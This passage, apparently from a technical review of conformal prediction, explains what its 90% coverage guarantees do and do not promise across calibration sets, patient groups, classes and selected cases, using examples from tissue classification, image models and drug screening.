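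The complaint's mathematical claim is correct. Its claim about clinicians is plausible, but the paper offers no survey or user test to support it. Specialists also discuss the problem openly. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the guarantee holds for any calibration set size n, and then immediately explain that coverage varies with the calibration set. They recommend about 1,000 examples, for which coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. The first statement is true on its own, which may be why people so easily repeat it without the explanation that follows.

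Kladny and colleagues also say that guarantees for the calibration set in use become meaningful only when that set is very large. This seems too pessimistic. With 200 examples, the Beta distribution gives a 95% probability that realised coverage is above 86%, and many hospitals would find that useful. Two hundred expert labels may be hard to get for a rare disease, but collecting them is feasible for common tissue types.

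### What the theorem adds to an ordinary estimate

One reply is that critics and enthusiasts both expect too much of the theorem. *On conformal prediction*, a blog post by Cherian prompted by Ben Recht's criticisms, treats split conformal prediction as a way to estimate a quantile, the score that 90% of future cases will not exceed. On this view, the conformal rule is just the 90% quantile of the calibration scores moved up slightly, usually by one place in the ranking.

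Suppose αn is a whole number, k′. The plain quantile is the (n−k′)-th smallest score, and its average coverage is (n−k′)/(n+1), which falls short of the target by (1−α)/(n+1). The conformal rule uses the next score up. Its realised coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n−k′+1 and k′, and its average exceeds the target by α/(n+1). (The post misprints the first parameter as n−k′−1, though the average it reports is correct.) The conformal rule therefore corrects an average shortfall of order 1/n, while the coverage from a single calibration set has a random error of order 1/√n.

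With 100 calibration examples, the correction raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%, but coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three points. Cherian simulated 10,000 calibrations of this size at each of 20 coverage levels and found that this variation was much larger than the shift from the correction.

The finite-sample correction matters most for small calibration sets and extreme quantiles. Even after the correction, coverage varies most between calibration sets in these cases, so the average that the theorem guarantees is the poorest guide to any one deployment. On this reading, good coverage with 1,000 examples comes mainly from holding out data the model has not seen. The theorem contributes little, and citing it as the reason to trust the system is a mistake.

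Cherian's argument explains the spread but doesn't reduce it. A more reassuring reply is that, with enough data, almost every calibration set gives coverage close to the target. Duchi (2025) proves in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that, with high probability over the calibration set, the plain quantile's realised coverage is within a small multiple of √(α(1−α)/n) of the target. The lower bound holds for any data distribution, but the upper bound requires the scores to have a density.

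A simpler version has a short proof. Realised coverage falls below 1−α−γ only if the threshold is below the 1−α−γ quantile of the population's scores. At least a fraction 1−α of the calibration scores must then be below that quantile, although each had a probability of less than about 1−α−γ of being there. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the wide margins for certified thresholds, limits the probability of such an excess to e^(−2nγ²). Duchi's sharper version uses an inequality that accounts for the low variance of rare events.

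How reassuring this is depends on n. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.10, the simple bound guarantees coverage of at least 86.6% with 90% probability. Duchi's bound raises this to 87.6%, and an exact calculation gives 88.7%. With ten examples, Duchi's bound guarantees only 22%, so the result supports the second premise for a developer with a thousand labelled cases but gives almost no support when there are only ten.

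A cleverer choice of threshold would not reduce this uncertainty. Duchi notes that even an estimate of a predictor's coverage from n examples has an error of about √(α(1−α)/n) at best. A developer who wants less uncertainty needs more labeled examples or outside knowledge about how the scores are distributed.

### Choosing a threshold for the set in use

A developer who cannot get more labels can still choose a more cautious threshold and state the remaining risk. High-probability methods do both through δ, and Kladny and colleagues exempt these methods from their criticism.

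The idea is older than conformal prediction. In the 1940s, statisticians studied tolerance limits, which contain a given share of a population with a given confidence. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how the classical results carry over to split conformal prediction. The simplest method runs the ordinary procedure with a smaller target error rate, α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For α = δ = 0.10, that rate is positive only with at least 116 calibration examples. Vovk also gives an exact binomial condition, equivalent to using the Beta distribution directly, which needs only 22 examples. Clopper–Pearson requires the same minimum for a single threshold fixed in advance.

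*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) applies the exact approach to surrogate models, which engineers use as fast approximations of slow simulations, such as those of airflow over a wing. Even a large set of simulations may contain few from the region of an aircraft where an engineer needs an error estimate. For 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the paper reports that about 46% of calibrated predictors have coverage below 90% and about 10% below 86%. The formula gives 45% and 9%.

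The user chooses a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and their method uses the lowest-ranked score that meets both as the threshold. For 100 examples, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. Average coverage rises to about 95%, so most users get more coverage than they asked for, but also wider intervals. If errors follow a bell curve, as in their example, the intervals become about 19% wider with 100 examples and about 5% wider with 1,000. A user who finds them too wide can accept a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence level. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a similar adjustment called Small-Sample Beta Correction.

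All of this depends on the split between training and calibration data. Bian and Barber (2023) explain in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that a method could meet a 90% average guarantee by covering every future case for 90% of the data sets it might have received and none for the other 10%. Split conformal prediction cannot behave this way with a reasonably large calibration set, because its realised coverage follows the Beta distribution.

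Some methods that reuse the training data lack this protection. Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer, with the new case included, and the jackknife+ trains one model for each example left out. A developer with few labels might prefer these methods because they make better use of scarce data. But Bian and Barber prove that, without further assumptions, either method can have near-zero coverage for roughly a fraction α of data sets.

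The proof uses a prediction algorithm designed to fail, and for α = 0.10 its bound gives no information until there are about 38,000 data points, so it doesn't predict how ordinary models behave. But Bian and Barber also found in experiments that coverage could vary a great deal from one data set to another when the fitted model was unstable. They do prove a high-probability guarantee for CV+, a variant of the jackknife+ that leaves out whole blocks of data, but with 10,000 examples in ten blocks and α = δ = 0.10, it guarantees coverage of only about 70%.

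### Calibration size and plausible coverage

For a 90% target, the table below gives the range of realised coverage across the middle 90% of calibration sets, calculated from the Beta distribution. The last column shows which score a developer should use instead to have a 90% chance of at least 90% coverage. If a system sets a separate threshold for each group of patients, the relevant row is the one that matches the number of examples in the group.

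| Calibration examples | Standard threshold | Middle 90% of realised coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Threshold for at least 90% coverage with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest score | 74.1% to 99.5% | 20% | none |
| 50 | 46th | 82.6% to 96.0% | 11% | 49th |
| 100 | 91st | 84.8% to 94.5% | 5.5% | 95th |
| 200 | 181st | 86.4% to 93.3% | 1.5% | 186th |
| 1,000 | 901st | 88.4% to 91.5% | under 0.1% | 913th |
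| 10,000 | 9,001st | 89.5% to 90.5% | under 0.1% | 9,039th |

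## One case, one group and the average over all cases

A hospital that calibrates its tissue classifier on 10,000 patches can expect realised coverage within about half a percentage point of 90%. That supports the second premise. The third premise, that the average applies to the case at hand, depends on how the misses are distributed across cases.

### Four meanings of 90% coverage

Here, X is the program's input for a case, Y is the true answer and C(X) is the prediction set. A claim of 90% coverage can mean any of four things.

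| Claim | Probability that must be at least 0.90 | For the tissue program |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | Y is in C(X) | Of all patches, 90% get a set with the right type |
| Group coverage | Y is in C(X), given that X belongs to group G | Of patches from patients under 25, 90% do |
| Class coverage | Y is in C(X), given that Y = k | Of patches that really are cancer-associated stroma, 90% do |
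| Coverage for one input | Y is in C(X), given that X = x | Of patches identical to this one, 90% do |

Split conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage. Suppose the guarantee is 90%, and coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds. Among 10,000 patients there are 1,000 misses, 550 of them in the small group of 1,000. An auditor who counts only the total will find nothing wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the misses may also fall on unfamiliar cases, where users most need reliable prediction sets.

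Group coverage and class coverage are easy to confuse. Groups are defined by something the clinician knows before reading the set, such as the patient's age, while classes are defined by the tissue type, which the clinician is trying to find out. Class coverage therefore resembles the sensitivity of a medical test. It gives the chance that the set lists stroma if the patch is stroma, which is different from the chance that this patch is stroma.

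Even 95% coverage for every single input would not protect a rare class. If every patch, whatever it looks like, has a 5% chance of being stroma and a 95% chance of being normal mucosa, a program that always returns only "normal mucosa" has 95% coverage for each input but never lists stroma when it is there.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every input

Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that a method must return useless sets if its guarantee holds for every input with no assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates the result for numerical outcomes, such as how far a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, such a method must return intervals of infinite expected length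 at almost every input.

A finite sample contains almost no information about any exact input. Suppose a method learns from n patients and guarantees, for any population, that its interval for a new patient with exact input x will contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Around x there is a neighbourhood so small that the chance of any of the n patients falling inside it is one in a million. A second population could be identical to the first except that everyone in this neighbourhood has an absurd outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure of 400 mmHg. The method would almost certainly receive the same data from both populations, and so return the same interval for x. But the guarantee must also hold in the second population, so the interval must include 400 about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other value, so each must be in the interval about 90% of the time, which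 makes the interval's expected length infinite.

With nine tissue types the sets can't be infinite, but by the same argument, each type must still appear with a probability of about 90%, so the average set contains at least 8.1 types. A program could meet the guarantee by returning all nine types 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, but those sets would be useless for identifying the tissue.

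One compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, whatever defines the group. Ordinary conformal prediction can achieve this if the developer lowers the allowed overall error rate from 10% to 1%. Even if all the misses then fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 10%. This makes the prediction sets much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can produce substantially smaller sets. For groups of 1%, this approach needs 99.9% coverage overall, and at least 999 calibration examples before it can set a finite threshold.

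These results limit what a developer can prove, but a good model with a well-chosen score may still have coverage close to 90% for nearly every patient. Coverage for one input also becomes attainable as the data grow, under the assumption that similar patients have similar distributions of outcomes.

A developer who doesn't want to make such an assumption can restrict the groups instead. The problem is easy for a short list of groups fixed in advance, and Barber and colleagues show that some infinite families are manageable too. The difficulty depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide up in every possible way. The VC dimension is d + 1 for groups such as "patients within a certain distance of this one", where d is the number of measurements per patient. Their method gives nearly the best intervals of its type when the VC dimension is small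 compared with the number of calibration patients in the smallest group. Once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, no method can substantially beat the crude approach. The method may well work with ten blood measurements and several thousand patients. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 measurements, which is far too many for a thousand calibration images.

Coverage for a single image may not be the right goal. Cherian's *On conformal prediction* raises, in a side note, the question of what is random about an image's label once the pixels are given. If the pixels determine the label, the prediction set for a particular image either contains that label or does not, so its coverage is either 100% or zero. Coverage of 90% makes sense only if we treat the image as one of many.

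### Recht's objection and Hullman's reply

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in a series of blog posts. In a passage quoted in the comments under Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Recht argues that conformal guarantees are misleading because they blur the difference between the probability that the algorithm is correct and the probability that the prediction is correct. He also argues that decisions based on the sets may change the population, which breaks exchangeability, and that when people can correct a bad decision later, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct".

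Hullman accepts these limits but denies that they make the sets useless. Hullman argues that no statement of uncertainty captures everything that could go wrong, so its value depends on the decision and on what the user would have had otherwise. In Hullman's example, a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network would otherwise see the network's single best guess or a fixed number of its top guesses. A conformal set grows when the network is less certain, which could help the doctor recognize hard cases. The set could also include a diagnosis that a hurried doctor had overlooked, or distract the doctor with one that does not apply. In a later post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman still often sees value in quantifying uncertainty, even incompletely, rather than stopping at a single estimate.

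In a reply to the first post, the statistician Andrew Gelman said that Recht's point about correcting mistakes applies better to a stream of small decisions than to one large decision that is hard to reverse. Another reader described a preregistered randomised trial in which people did tasks more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee.

Recht is right about what the guarantee covers, and Hullman does not dispute it. In her reply, she defends showing the sets to a doctor, which can be worthwhile even if nobody knows the probability that a particular set is right, but she does not defend the third premise. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that coverage alone does not specify how to act, so the evidence that sets improve decisions has to come from trials like the one above.

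### Which patients count as similar

People reason from frequencies to single cases, often sensibly. If an operation succeeds nine times in ten, a patient has good reason to expect success.

Choosing a coverage figure is harder when the doctor knows more about the patient. In the worked example, a patient in the small group belongs to two classes, all patients, with 90% coverage, and the small group, with 45%. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here favours the 45% figure.

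This advice is hard to follow when classes overlap. Suppose coverage is 94% among women and 45% among patients under 25, and the patient is a woman of 22. Neither figure determines the coverage for young women, and the hospital may have seen too few of them to measure it precisely. If it has seen 20, and the set contained the truth for 18 of them, the true coverage could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If the class is narrowed to this patient alone, there are no past cases from which to estimate coverage, which is the situation in the impossibility theorem.

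*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* examines what a judge can learn from an algorithm's prediction when deciding a particular case. It cites the argument that a strategy can benefit the decision maker in the long run and still lead to unjust decisions in individual cases.

A frequency is a good guide to one patient when the class is large enough to measure that frequency and nothing known about the patient distinguishes them from the rest of the class. Developers can partly test the second condition by looking for features that predict when the prediction sets miss the true label. One commenter on Hullman's post also wants decision makers to be able to inspect the reference class behind a probability, including its sample size, which seems a reasonable minimum. A pathologist is less likely to misread "90%, from 10,000 patches of all kinds" than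 "90%" alone.

### Classes that the average hides

Uneven coverage is common enough in practice to matter. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) measured coverage class by class for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that classify images by matching them to written class names. One test used Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 classes of car. The calibration and test images came from the same collection, so the theorem applied. CLIP's average coverage was 90%, but its coverage for the worst class was 18%.

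With few test images per class, the worst class may have low coverage by chance. Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated a system with true coverage of 90% in every class. Its worst class fell below 56% in only 2.5% of simulations, so chance cannot explain coverage of 18%. The more likely cause is that some cars are much harder to recognise than others. CLIP identified the right class 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% for OpenCLIP and SigLIP. With those two models, fewer than 1% of classes had coverage below 56%.

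The hidden failures were more widespread when Sharma and Dutta calibrated on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and tested on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. The guarantee no longer applied, but average coverage was still about 86%, which a developer might accept as close enough to the target. Yet 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, which chance would almost never produce with 50 sketches per class, and the worst class had 0% coverage. Prediction sets contained the correct class 97% to 99% of the time when the model's first choice was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. High coverage on the classes that the models already recognised well therefore kept the average up.

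Using larger models or a higher coverage target did not help much. Larger models were more accurate, but 10% to 13% of classes stayed below the floor. Raising CLIP's overall target to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage only to 31%, with prediction sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 classes. A developer also could not have identified the vulnerable classes in advance from the photographs, because each class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage on sketches.

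Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, applied conformal prediction to four collections of chemical compounds, each with a yes-or-no label. With two classes and overall coverage exactly on target, the minority class's shortfall equals the majority class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of majority to minority size. In the data on which compounds enter the brain, the majority is 3.26 times as large as the minority. Majority coverage was 98.1%, which is 8.1 points above the target and implies a minority shortfall of about 26 points. The measured shortfall was 25 points.

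| Data | Minority share | Minority coverage, one threshold | Minority coverage, a threshold per class | Average set size, one threshold | Average set size, a threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Tox21 (one toxicity test) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
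| ClinTox (toxic in trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

The identity gives the size of the minority's shortfall once we know the majority's surplus, but it does not explain the surplus. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) explains that the majority class contributes most of the calibration scores, so a single threshold settles near the majority's quantile. A rare class is then covered less often if the model also predicts it less accurately, as often happens when the training data contain few examples of it. In ClinTox, the toxic class is rarer than the 10% error rate the guarantee allows, so a program that never listed "toxic" would still meet the guarantee, with coverage of about 92%.

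The usual checks on the BBBP compound data gave little sign of the low minority coverage, since the model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and its overall coverage was 90.2%. A neural network that takes molecular structure as input had minority coverage of 63.3%, almost the same as the original model's, so the problem was not limited to one kind of classifier.

### A separate threshold for each group or class

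The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group on its own examples. This is often called Mondrian conformal prediction, and Vovk's 2012 paper covers it. For groups such as age bands, the program looks up the patient's group and applies that group's threshold. When the groups are the classes being predicted, the program doesn't yet know the correct class, so it compares each candidate class's score with the threshold for that class. The ranking argument then applies within each group or class, so average coverage in each is at least 90%.

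In the compound data, this brought minority coverage close to or above 90% in all four collections. Part of the overshoot on ClinTox comes from rounding. With about 28 toxic compounds for calibration, the rule picks the 27th smallest score, which gives average coverage of 93%.

The larger sets matter more, because with only two possible labels, an average size of 1.75 means that at least three-quarters of the ClinTox compounds received both, which amounts to no answer. Separate thresholds restored the coverage without improving the classifier. They replaced sets that confidently left out the toxic label with sets that included both labels, which is a better way to fail when screening drugs.

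The data requirement now applies to each group separately. As with a single threshold, each group needs at least nine examples for 90% coverage and hundreds for stable coverage. Having more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will have low coverage by chance. With 20 groups of 50 calibration examples each, there is about a 90% chance that at least one has coverage below 85%.

Sharma and Dutta measured how many labels this takes on the sketches. With five or fewer labelled sketches per class, the program had to return all 1,000 classes every time. With ten per class, coverage for the worst class was 41% to 46%, and with 15 per class, or 15,000 labels in total, it was 50% to 55%. These low figures are mostly due to chance variation in small calibration sets rather than a failure of the method. By the Beta formula, the lowest coverage among 1,000 valid thresholds would typically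 be about 48% with ten examples each and 62% with 15, even without measurement noise.

Methods that needed fewer labels did not fix coverage for the worst classes. Class thresholds learned from photographs correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20 with those the sketches required. Pooling similar classes left coverage for the worst class near zero.

### Groups that overlap

Patients belong to many groups at once. Giving every combination of groups its own threshold is impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for each group on a list and apply the largest threshold among each patient's groups. The guarantee then holds for every sufficiently large group on the list, but the prediction sets can be wider than necessary.

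Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a finer method. In its simplest form, the threshold is a base value plus an adjustment for each listed group that contains the patient:

1. Give the new case a candidate answer and add its score to the calibration scores.
2. Fit the base value and the adjustments by quantile regression, which places the fitted threshold so that about 90% of the scores lie at or below it. Because each group has its own adjustment, this holds within every listed group at once.
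3. Keep the candidate answer if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for this patient, and repeat for the other answers.

Including the new case in the fit makes it interchangeable with the calibration cases, as in the original ranking argument. Average coverage is therefore at least 90% in every listed group, even where groups overlap. Coverage may exceed 90% because the fitted threshold can pass exactly through as many scores as there are adjustable numbers, and those scores count as covered. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, with 20 adjustable numbers and 1,000 calibration examples, the upper limit on the excess is about 20 percentage points, which has no effect because coverage can't exceed 100% anyway. With 10,000 examples, the limit falls to about two points.

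Still, only the groups on the list get their own guarantees. Separate guarantees for women and for patients under 25 do not imply one for women under 25, unless that group is also on the list. The full method allows adjustments much more general than those based on group membership, but, as Hullman points out, someone still has to choose them.

### Training a classifier to find the misses

Developers can protect only the groups they think of, so they also need a way to find the ones they missed. The usual check sorts test cases into groups and compares coverage, which works poorly if the groups are badly chosen or small. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the search into a prediction problem. If coverage really is 90% for every input, nobody can predict from the input which sets will miss. Their diagnostic, the excess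 risk of the target coverage or ERT, works as follows:

1. For each labelled test case, record whether the prediction set contained the truth.
2. Train a second classifier on four-fifths of these cases to predict that record from the inputs.
3. On the remaining fifth, compare its predictions with the constant prediction of 90%, and rotate until every case has served as a test.

If the second classifier does better than the constant, coverage varies with the input. The version that Braun and colleagues recommend needs only a prediction of whether coverage for a case is above or below 90%. When the prediction is "above", the case scores +0.1 if the set contained the truth and −0.9 if it did not. When the prediction is "below", the signs reverse. The average score estimates how far coverage typically lies from 90%. In the worked example, a classifier that could recognise the small group would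 score 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09, a typical deviation of nine percentage points, while one that could not tell the groups apart would score zero.

A weak classifier thus understates the problem, and the expected score never exceeds the true deviation. Braun and colleagues tested the diagnostic on synthetic data with eight input features, only one of which affected the outcome. With 1,500 test cases, it estimated a deviation of 0.091, against a true value of 0.098. For ideal sets with equal coverage everywhere, it estimated −0.005. A standard measure based on clusters of similar inputs gave 0.016 and 0.014 respectively, and its values for the two situations barely differed even with 5,000 cases.

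A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The second classifier may have missed a pattern, and the score is an average, so a small group may barely affect it. If 1% of patients had no coverage and the rest had 90.9%, the true deviation would be only 1.8 points. With 1,500 test cases, the classifier would have about 15 of those patients to learn from. The estimate for the ideal sets also varied by 0.9 points from run to run.

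## Cases picked out by the system's own output

Users often act on a group of cases picked out by the program's output, and a guarantee that holds on average over all cases may not hold for that group. A hospital might automatically file every tissue patch whose prediction set contains a single answer and send the rest to a pathologist. A drug company tests the compounds with the highest predicted activity, and a ward responds to the patients who trigger an alert. A developer can set a threshold for each age group in advance because patients' ages are on record before the program runs, but these groups exist only after it has run.

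Suppose the tissue program processes 1,000 patches. It gives a single answer for 600 of them, and 85% of those answers are right. The other 400 get larger sets of answers, 97.5% of which contain the right one. That makes 510 + 390 = 900 patches covered, which is exactly the guaranteed 90%. But the program is wrong on 15% of the single-answer patches, which no pathologist sees, and these account for 90 of the 100 misses.

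Small sets tend to miss the truth more often because they have fewer chances to contain it. High predictions have a similar problem, since a compound may rank near the top because it is active or because the model overestimates its activity, and a shortlist of top candidates includes both kinds.

### How far the error rate can rise

The ordinary guarantee still limits the miss rate among the cases a user acts on. If a fraction α of all cases miss and the user acts on a fraction s, at most α/s of the selected cases can miss. With α = 0.10, the limit is 16.7% when the user acts on 60% of cases and 50% when the user acts on 20%. When the user acts on 10% or fewer, every selected case could miss.

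When there are only two possible answers, the error rate reaches this limit. A set with both answers always contains the correct one, so every error comes from a single-answer set or an empty one. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the error rate of single-answer sets as (α − e)/s, where e is the share of empty sets and s the share of single-answer sets. Nobody knows these shares in advance, but a developer can estimate them by counting each kind of set.

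*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives a severe example from a search for compounds active against HIV, where only 3% of the candidates were active. Jin and Candès shortlisted every compound whose prediction set contained only "active". Overall coverage was almost exactly on target, but at 90% coverage about 80% of the shortlisted compounds were inactive. Raising coverage to 99% still left more than 35% inactive. If no prediction sets were empty, the formula implies that about 12.5% of all compounds were shortlisted at the 90% level. Since only 3% were active, most of the shortlist had to be inactive.

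### Two guarantees for selected cases

Selection-conditional coverage is the probability that a case's prediction set contains the truth, given that the selection rule picked the case. Jin and Ren (2024) describe it in *Confidence on the Focal* as an achievable substitute for coverage at every input.

The false coverage rate applies to a batch of new cases. It is the expected value of

(selected cases whose sets miss the truth) / (selected cases),

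where a batch with no selected cases counts as zero.

The false coverage rate and selection-conditional coverage can differ a great deal. Suppose a system sees one patient at a time and raises an alert for one in ten, and the prediction set is wrong for every patient with an alert. The false coverage rate is only 10%, because the nine in ten patients without an alert count as zero, but selection-conditional coverage is zero. Jin and Ren point out that any method with ordinary 90% coverage meets a 10% limit on the false coverage rate when there is only one new case.

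When the number of alerts varies from day to day, the false coverage rate can be high even though most alerts have correct sets. Suppose half of all days bring one alert with a wrong set and the other half bring 19 alerts with correct sets. Then 95% of alerts have correct sets, but the false coverage rate is 50% because it gives each day equal weight. With a shortlist of fixed length, each day contributes the same number of cases, so 90% selection-conditional coverage keeps the false coverage rate at or below 10%.

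### Recalibrating on cases the rule would have picked

The crude approach to small groups, which lowers the error rate of every set, also works for selected cases. A user who will act on 60% of cases and wants a false coverage rate of at most 10% needs sets with a 6% error rate. This works when the selection does not depend on the calibration data, but it usually makes the sets larger than necessary. Such corrections also do not necessarily give conditional coverage. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the parallel problem for estimated quantities, shows that Bonferroni-corrected intervals can have the right coverage overall but too little among the data sets that led to a particular selection.

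Bao, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, proposed the main alternative, which compares selected cases with other selected cases:

1. Write the selection rule down precisely enough to run it on calibration cases.
2. Run it on the calibration set and keep only the cases it picks.
3. Set a new threshold from the scores of those cases, using the usual n+1 rule with n equal to the number kept.
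4. Apply this threshold to the new cases that the rule picks.

Suppose the tissue program's original threshold came from earlier data, and the hospital now labels 1,000 fresh patches. The program gives a single answer for 600 of them, and 510 of those answers are correct. The new threshold is the 541st smallest of the 600 scores, so the sets for these patches grow until 541 of the 600 contain the correct label.

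The ranking argument works again if the selected calibration cases and the selected new case are still exchangeable. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that they are when the selection rule is symmetric, meaning the order of the cases does not affect which ones it picks. Reordering the selected cases then leaves the selection unchanged, so every order remains equally likely. A cut-off is symmetric if it is fixed in advance or set at a percentile of the calibration and new cases pooled together.

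A shortlist of the top 60 new cases does not treat new and calibration cases symmetrically, because calibration cases are not eligible for it. Bao and colleagues fix this by keeping the calibration cases that rank above the 61st new case rather than the 60th. They use the 61st because a calibration case swapped for one on the shortlist would stay there as long as it ranked above the best new case left off.

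Jin and Ren turned this thought experiment into a general method. They swap each calibration case with the selected new case, rerun the selection, and keep the calibration case if the rule picks it in its new position. This gives exact selection-conditional coverage for any rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, including rules that choose the best candidates within a budget. The method also works when the rule selects cases with single-answer sets and the threshold that produced those sets came from the same calibration data. Simply keeping the calibration cases with single answers does not preserve exchangeability exactly in this setting, because a swap can change the threshold.

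All of these methods require a selection rule that someone can rerun on the calibration patches. A pathologist who looks at each patch and its prediction set and decides which sets to trust is also selecting cases. The calibration patches never went through that step, so the developer does not know which of them to keep.

### What recalibration costs

Bao and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of synthetic data, with 200 calibration cases, 200 new cases and a 10% target for the false coverage rate. In the first, outcomes vary more when the true average is extreme, and in the second, the noise is constant but the relationship is nonlinear. The table shows averages over 1,000 repetitions, with widths relative to the ordinary conformal interval.

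| Data | Cases selected | Misses, ordinary | Misses, recalibrated | Extra width, recalibrated | Extra width, crude repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | Predictions below a fixed cut-off | 14.7% | 9.8% | 19% | 50% |
| Varying noise | Shortlist with a limit on false picks | 13.2% | 5.5% | 62% | 128% |
| Varying noise | 60 lowest predictions | 15.3% | 9.7% | 22% | 52% |
| Constant noise | Predictions below a fixed cut-off | 17.0% | 9.8% | 24% | 36% |
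| Constant noise | Shortlist with a limit on false picks | 15.8% | 9.9% | 20% | 32% |
| Constant noise | 60 lowest predictions | 17.7% | 9.8% | 26% | 39% |

In five of the six settings, recalibration made the intervals about a fifth to a quarter wider. Coverage fell much further short on real house prices, where ordinary 90% intervals contained the true price for only 61.5% of the selected houses. Recalibration raised coverage to 91.4%.

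Selection can also favour the easy cases. Bao and colleagues predicted how strongly drugs bind to their targets, using 2,000 drug-target pairs for calibration and 2,000 new ones. The ordinary intervals for the most promising pairs were wider than necessary, and recalibration shortened them. Jin and Ren used the same collection, but with a differently built model and a separate cut-off for each target, and found that the ordinary intervals for the selected pairs were too narrow.

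The choice of score can reverse the effect of selection on coverage. Jin and Ren ran 1,000 experiments on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, each time dividing the data into training, calibration and test sets. With one common score, ordinary prediction sets covered the highest-ranked compounds too often and the lowest-ranked too rarely, while a simpler score produced the opposite pattern. A developer therefore has to measure coverage among the selected cases and can't assume that selection raises or lowers it.

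Their hospital experiment is closer to the single-answer example. They predicted the length of intensive-care stays, using 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing, then selected the patients whose predicted intervals spanned five days or less. These intervals missed the true length of stay more often than promised, though a hospital might take their shortness as a sign of confidence. Recalibration widened the intervals and brought the error rate back to the target.

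Calibrating only on the cases the rule picks also shrinks the calibration set. If a rule picks 5% of cases, a calibration set of 1,000 shrinks to about 50. For a shortlist of 20 compounds in Jin and Ren's HIV data, only about 20 of some 16,000 calibration compounds would remain. With so few, the Beta formula gives about an 18% chance that coverage falls below 85%.

### When the selected sets have to stay small

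Recalibration doesn't fully solve the hospital's problem. After the threshold rises, some of the 600 patches have two possible answers and must go to a pathologist. Suppose 450 still have one answer, and 54 of the remaining 59 misses are among them. The hospital then files 450 patches automatically, and 12% of them have the wrong answer. The error rate is this high because filing only the patches with one answer is a second selection, which the recalibration didn't account for.

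Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, choose the cases and build their sets together. The user first defines which sets are informative, such as those with one answer or those that exclude a particular class. For a batch of m new cases, their first method, InfoSP, works like this:

1. Build ordinary sets with error rate α and keep the k cases whose sets are informative.
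2. Rebuild the sets for those cases with the smaller error rate αk/m.
3. Drop any case whose set is no longer informative, update k, and repeat until no more cases drop out.

In the tissue example, 600 of the 1,000 patches have a single answer, so the procedure lowers the allowed error rate from 10% to 6%. If only 500 sets still have one answer at that rate, it lowers the rate to 5%, and it might settle at 480 patches and 4.8%. That rate implies about 48 expected misses among all 1,000 patches, so even if every miss fell on a selected patch, the error rate there would be 48 out of 480, or 10%. The full proof is harder because the same calibration data affect both the selection and the sets. The guarantee requires the hospital to send 120 more patches to a pathologist.

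Gazin and colleagues tested this on small photographs of birds, cats and dogs, using 5,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images in each of 100 runs. In one task, they reported only sets that ruled out at least one animal, and in another, only sets that ruled out birds. Ordinary conformal sets exceeded the 10% target error rate by about half, while InfoSP stayed within it. InfoSP reported fewer sets, but their average size was similar.

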